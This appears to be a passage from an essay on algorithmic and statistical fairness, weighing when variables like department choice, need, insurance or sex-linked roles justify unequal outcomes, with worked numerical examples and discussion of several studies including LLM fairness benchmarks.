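Foulds and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about merit. According to the principle of *infra-marginality*, an inquiry into bias should take account of differences between groups in merit or risk. If fewer members of one group are qualified, we should expect a fair employer to hire fewer of them. The tradition of *intersectionality* began with the observation that racism and sexism together harm black women more than the sum of their separate effects. Its adherents accept that merit and risk differ between groups, but attribute much of the difference to racism, poverty and mass incarceration.

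Suppose two university applicants both score 70 in an exam, but one would have scored 80 without years of stress, poor health care and prejudice. Someone who takes merit as given treats them alike, while someone who sees merit as partly the product of oppression thinks the 70 understates what that applicant could have achieved. A model that predicts grades accurately will reproduce the disadvantage, so Foulds and colleagues separate predicting how students will perform from deciding whom to admit. They argue that parity between groups is usually desirable if potential is much the same in every group.

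Their argument is a good reason not to treat accurate predictions as automatically fair. But a hospital hiring a surgeon needs someone who is skilled now, whatever explains that skill. Parity between groups is also an imprecise way to compensate individuals. It may mainly help the most privileged members of a disadvantaged group, and it does nothing for poor members of an advantaged one. Dividing people into finer groups reduces this problem but leaves fewer people in each group.

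Foulds and colleagues also accept that choice of department can legitimately explain a disparity. This is in tension with the rest of their argument, because the upbringing that affects grades can also affect where people apply, as Bickel and colleagues' remark on socialisation suggests. Department choice might be treated differently from grades because a woman who applied to English may not want a place in engineering, while someone with poor grades usually still wants the place they were denied. That reason works only if her preference is real and not a reaction to expected mistreatment.

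### Does an unjust cause require parity?

Hertweck and colleagues test the idea that injustice makes statistical parity necessary. They distinguish four stages in a decision: a person's potential at birth, the abilities they develop, the measurements of those abilities, and the decision itself. *Life's bias* consists of everything that leads people with equal potential to develop unequal abilities. *Measurement bias* makes people's abilities look more unequal than they are.

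Their example is a lender whose records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. If lenders have been more lenient when men pay late, the records contain measurement bias. If women are more often single parents and really find it harder to repay, the cause is life's bias, which may or may not be unjust.

This suggests that statistical parity is required if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has caused a disparity between them. Hertweck and colleagues find this rule plausible but reject it because of two imaginary cases.

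In one hypothetical case, discrimination has left mothers in a "green" group so poor that they have to live near factories, where pollution causes a severe disorder in some of their children. Doctors can cure it before birth with a therapy that causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The disorder will develop in 30 of every 1,000 green fetuses and 10 of every 1,000 "orange" ones, so doctors who follow the test treat 3% of green fetuses and 1% of orange ones. To treat 2% of each group, they would have to leave ten green children with the disorder and give ten healthy orange children migraines for every 1,000 fetuses in each group. Equal treatment rates would harm those 20 children and help nobody, even though the groups have equal potential and the cause of the gap is unjust.

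So a variable can be the product of injustice and still be the right one to condition on. Need explains the whole gap in treatment here, and the doctors are right to treat patients according to need. Unlike the firm that cited its own biased promotions to explain unequal pay, the doctors did not create the difference they are responding to.

The example is convincing because nobody wants a therapy they don't need. University places are different because most rejected applicants wanted one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place on a course that is too demanding can harm a student. This is sometimes true, but an applicant who narrowly misses a place would usually have benefited from it. Need also differs from merit because an injustice that makes people ill strengthens their claim to treatment, so a decision based on need directs help to them. An injustice that lowers people's exam results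 weakens their claim to a place, so a decision based on merit can add to their losses.

Hertweck and colleagues use the other case to argue that parity can matter even when no injustice is involved. After a flood, a rescue service sends its drones mostly to a densely populated city, where each flight saves more people. One group lives mainly in the city and the other mainly in the suburbs, because both mildly prefer neighbours like themselves. They say that everyone equally deserves rescue, and that nobody should be held responsible for living in a suburb when their life is at stake.

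Hertweck and colleagues admit that this case is less robust, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in each place, and the service can make 100 flights. A flight to the city saves four people and a flight to the suburbs saves one. Sending every flight to the city would save 400 people, all from the city. Equal chances would require 80 flights to the suburbs and 20 to the city, which would save 80 people in each place. Parity would save 240 fewer people. They recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. The example shows that residence is an uncomfortable excuse for leaving one group to drown, but not that the service should enforce parity.

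### What the decision-maker controls

Another approach is to consider what the decision-maker could have done differently. A department can't change where people apply, and it often can't change how many places it has. If it treats its applicants fairly, it has met its responsibility. The university decides how many places each department gets, so the same explanation is weaker when the university offers it. The university in the first section's example could have closed the gap by moving places to medicine. It may have good reasons for the original numbers, such as the cost of training doctors, but it has to give them.

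The best argument for this approach is that it directs complaints to whoever can act on them. Blaming an admissions committee for what happened in schools gives the committee no way to improve and excuses the schools. Foulds and colleagues use a similar idea in a score that measures only the bias an algorithm itself introduces. They describe it as slightly more politically conservative than their main definition.

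One objection is that every institution can blame another. If a school steers girls away from mathematics, a university that requires mathematics and an employer that requires the university's degree can each treat all their applicants alike and still pass on the resulting gap. Employers who base pay on previous salaries also pass on earlier pay gaps.

A broader view of control partly answers this objection. A university controls its entry requirements, introductory courses and reputation among women, even though it doesn't control its applicants' schooling. It also controls more over ten years than over one. The rest of the objection stands, because control mainly determines who is to blame. A woman who lost opportunities at several stages may have been treated unjustly even if no single institution caused most of the loss.

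### Is the explanatory variable part of the category?

The arguments so far treat sex and choice of department as separate things. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this separation in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to department assumes *modularity*, meaning that one could change that arrow and leave everything else as it was. It therefore assumes that "sex" would mean what it means now even if women and men no longer differed in what they studied.

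Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is false because sex is a social category as well as a trait of individuals. Expectations about what women study, earn and do at home are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society, just as the power to sign laws is part of being president and not an effect of it. These expectations also help to explain why discrimination by sex is a more serious wrong than discrimination by eye colour. An analyst who holds all of them fixed does not isolate the effect of sex, because the comparison leaves out much of what makes sex matter.

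An employer might mark down everyone who has taken time off to raise children. Women and men with equally long career breaks would fare the same, but childcare is so closely tied to women's social role that it would be odd to say the rule has nothing to do with sex.

The argument is less persuasive for choice of department. A woman who applies to engineering is still a woman, even if her choice is unusual. We can also ask, as with the prosecutor who reads a suspect's file, whether an admissions officer would have decided differently if the same file had a man's name on it. An experimenter can test this by changing the name, without changing society, and a court may need to know the result.

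Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept that result and still deny that it measures the whole effect of sex. They think we should ask how the social meaning of the category would change if the features associated with it were different. That question helps explain why a practice is wrong, but auditors couldn't apply it as a test. We would also still have to decide which features are part of the category and which are merely common among its members.

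### Need, preference and insurance in health care

Health researchers have had to apply these distinctions when measuring unequal care. *Unequal Treatment*, a 2003 report by the US Institute of Medicine, distinguishes a *difference* in care between racial groups from a *disparity*. On the usual reading, a difference is a disparity if it is due to income, insurance or doctors' prejudice, but not if it is due to clinical need or patients' preferences.

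Other papers describe the definition differently, and their readings can lead to very different results. *Incorporating translational research with clinical research to increase effectiveness in healthcare* reports that the definition also excludes differences due to "access-related factors", which could well include insurance. According to *Disparities in the Clinical Encounter*, a disparity is whatever remains after accounting for other potentially mediating factors, including income.

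Suppose that clinics treat the following shares of patients with depression, regardless of race.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 60% | 20% |
| Low need | 30% | 10% |

Half of the white patients and three-quarters of the black patients have high need. Insurance is unrelated to need within each group, but 80% of the white patients and only 50% of the black patients are insured. The clinics therefore treat 39% of white patients and 35% of black patients.

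| What the analyst adjusts for | White patients' advantage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 points |
| Need | 9 points |
| Need and insurance | 0 points |

The raw gap understates the disparity because black patients need more care. If they had the same needs as the white patients, the clinics would treat only 30% of them. Adjusting for insurance as well removes the gap, because the clinics treat black and white patients with the same need and insurance at the same rate. The gap adjusted for both need and insurance describes the clinics' conduct, while the nine-point gap adjusted for need alone describes how well the whole health system serves people with the same needs.

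Thomas McGuire and colleagues applied the definition to outpatient mental health care in *Implementing the Institute of Medicine Definition of Disparities* (2006). They statistically adjusted the health of black and Latino patients to match that of white patients, but left differences in income and similar factors in place. This method showed larger disparities for both groups than other common methods did, because it counted differences in care that resulted from income as part of the disparity.

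Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, generalises the approach. He calls the variables that an analyst may fairly adjust for *allowable*. Choosing them involves a judgement about equity, and he points out that the analyst has to choose twice, once to define the disparity and again to define the imagined intervention that would reduce it.

The second choice can change how much of the disparity a programme removes. Suppose 75% of the white patients and 50% of the black patients have jobs, and that jobs affect treatment only through insurance. Among white patients, 90% of those with jobs and 50% of those without are insured. A programme that gave black patients the same chance of insurance as white patients with the same employment status would insure 70% of black patients and reduce the disparity from nine points to three. A programme that ignored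 employment would insure 80% of them and remove the disparity. Someone who evaluates only the first programme has accepted employment as a fair reason for people to lack insurance, perhaps without noticing.

Jackson's formulas also improve on asking only which variables to "control for", because they let an analyst adjust for a variable without treating it as a fair reason for unequal outcomes. For example, estimating the effect of insurance may require data on income, because insured people tend to be richer and income may affect treatment in other ways. Adding income to an ordinary regression would also remove income's contribution to the disparity. With Jackson's formulas, an analyst can use income to estimate the effect of insurance and still count income's contribution to the disparity.

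It is hard to decide when patients' preferences justify unequal outcomes. If black patients decline a treatment more often because doctors have treated their relatives badly, the resulting difference is justified under the usual definition, even though the health system helped to create it. It would be more reasonable to accept only preferences that patients formed with good information and without such experiences, but medical records rarely show how a preference arose.

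### What people choose when asked

Another approach is to ask people who might be subject to such decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier studies, reports that people consider it fairest to use information directly related to the decision and least fair to use unrelated information. People generally opposed using race and gender in a tool for assessing defendants before trial, but support rose substantially when researchers explained that this could improve outcomes for minorities.

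In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating system. Participants chose the features on which the system should not discriminate, then picked or designed a fairness measure for each one. The analysis covers 128 feature-measure pairs from 26 people.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure of the participant's own | 28 |
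| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Statistical parity | 0 |

*Equal opportunity* here means that among people who really are creditworthy, each group is equally likely to get a good rating. Twenty of the 26 participants used more than one measure. Three of them chose conditional statistical parity for the number of dependants an applicant has. One explained that a bank lending to someone with many dependants should also look at salary or savings.

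No participants chose overall parity, which suggests they thought some differences between applicants could justify different ratings. The popularity of counterfactual fairness also suggests this because, unlike in Kusner and colleagues' definition, participants imagined changing one feature while all the others stayed the same. A system can pass the participants' test and still rate women lower because they earn less, even if discrimination caused the lower earnings.

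The study is qualitative by design, so it is weak evidence about public opinion. Most participants were under 40, and each saw descriptions of the measures' strengths and weaknesses that may have influenced them. The analysis also left out four people who cared mainly about whether applicants could afford a loan, and who might have accepted financial explanations most readily. Besides, a majority can be wrong about fairness. The interviews do show that people given time to think don't apply one rule to every feature.

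### Is the comparison within strata always the right answer?

Some tests of language models treat it as settled that fairness should be judged within strata. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, describes a benchmark of causal reasoning and illustrates it with a case of Simpson's paradox. Department A admits a smaller share of its applicants than Department B, but it admits a larger share of science applicants and a larger share of humanities applicants. The question is whether A is less fair than B. According to the answer provided, a model should refuse to draw that conclusion from the overall rates and say that comparisons belong within relevant strata.

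The refusal is correct, but the reason given is incomplete. The example compares two departments but gives no information about how either treats women and men. A department isn't unfair just because it is hard to enter, so neither the overall rates nor the rates within strata answer the question. The reason also depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Ratings that each department gave its own applicants, for instance, would raise the same doubts as Harvard's personal rating. The benchmark's separate label for cases missing critical information would suit the question of which department is fairer.

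A model that learned to always compare people within strata would clear a firm that paid women and men equally within each grade but promoted men more often. A better approach is to examine how people came to be in each stratum and whether that is a good reason for the difference in outcomes.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that statistics cannot supply a reason that justifies unequal outcomes. They studied the characters that language models invent. When they asked each of six models 30 times to create an American chief executive, between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women are 33% of actual chief executives in the United States and 49.8% of the population. Both figures are accurate, but that does not make either one the right standard. Using the 33% figure means choosing to reflect the present workforce, including the effects of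 any discrimination that shaped it. That would make sense for a simulation of the labour market, but other uses would need a separate justification.

Conditional statistical parity requires a choice of "legitimate" factors, and Zheng and colleagues note that this choice involves a moral judgment that nobody can derive from the data. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI service that works better for paying subscribers, which seems fair but can exclude poorer people. The paper suggests that developers reduce the correlation between such a factor and social class, or set a threshold for when the factor may count. A threshold alone would not be enough, because even a strongly correlated factor, such as medical need, can be a good reason for unequal outcomes.

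Zheng and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a standard. They start by giving each person equal weight unless someone has defended a reason for treating people differently, and they acknowledge that this starting point is itself a moral commitment. It doesn't determine which reasons are good enough. A university that defends unequal outcomes by citing applicants' choice of department would have to explain how freely they chose, what it did to shape those choices, and why it provided so few places in the departments that women preferred.
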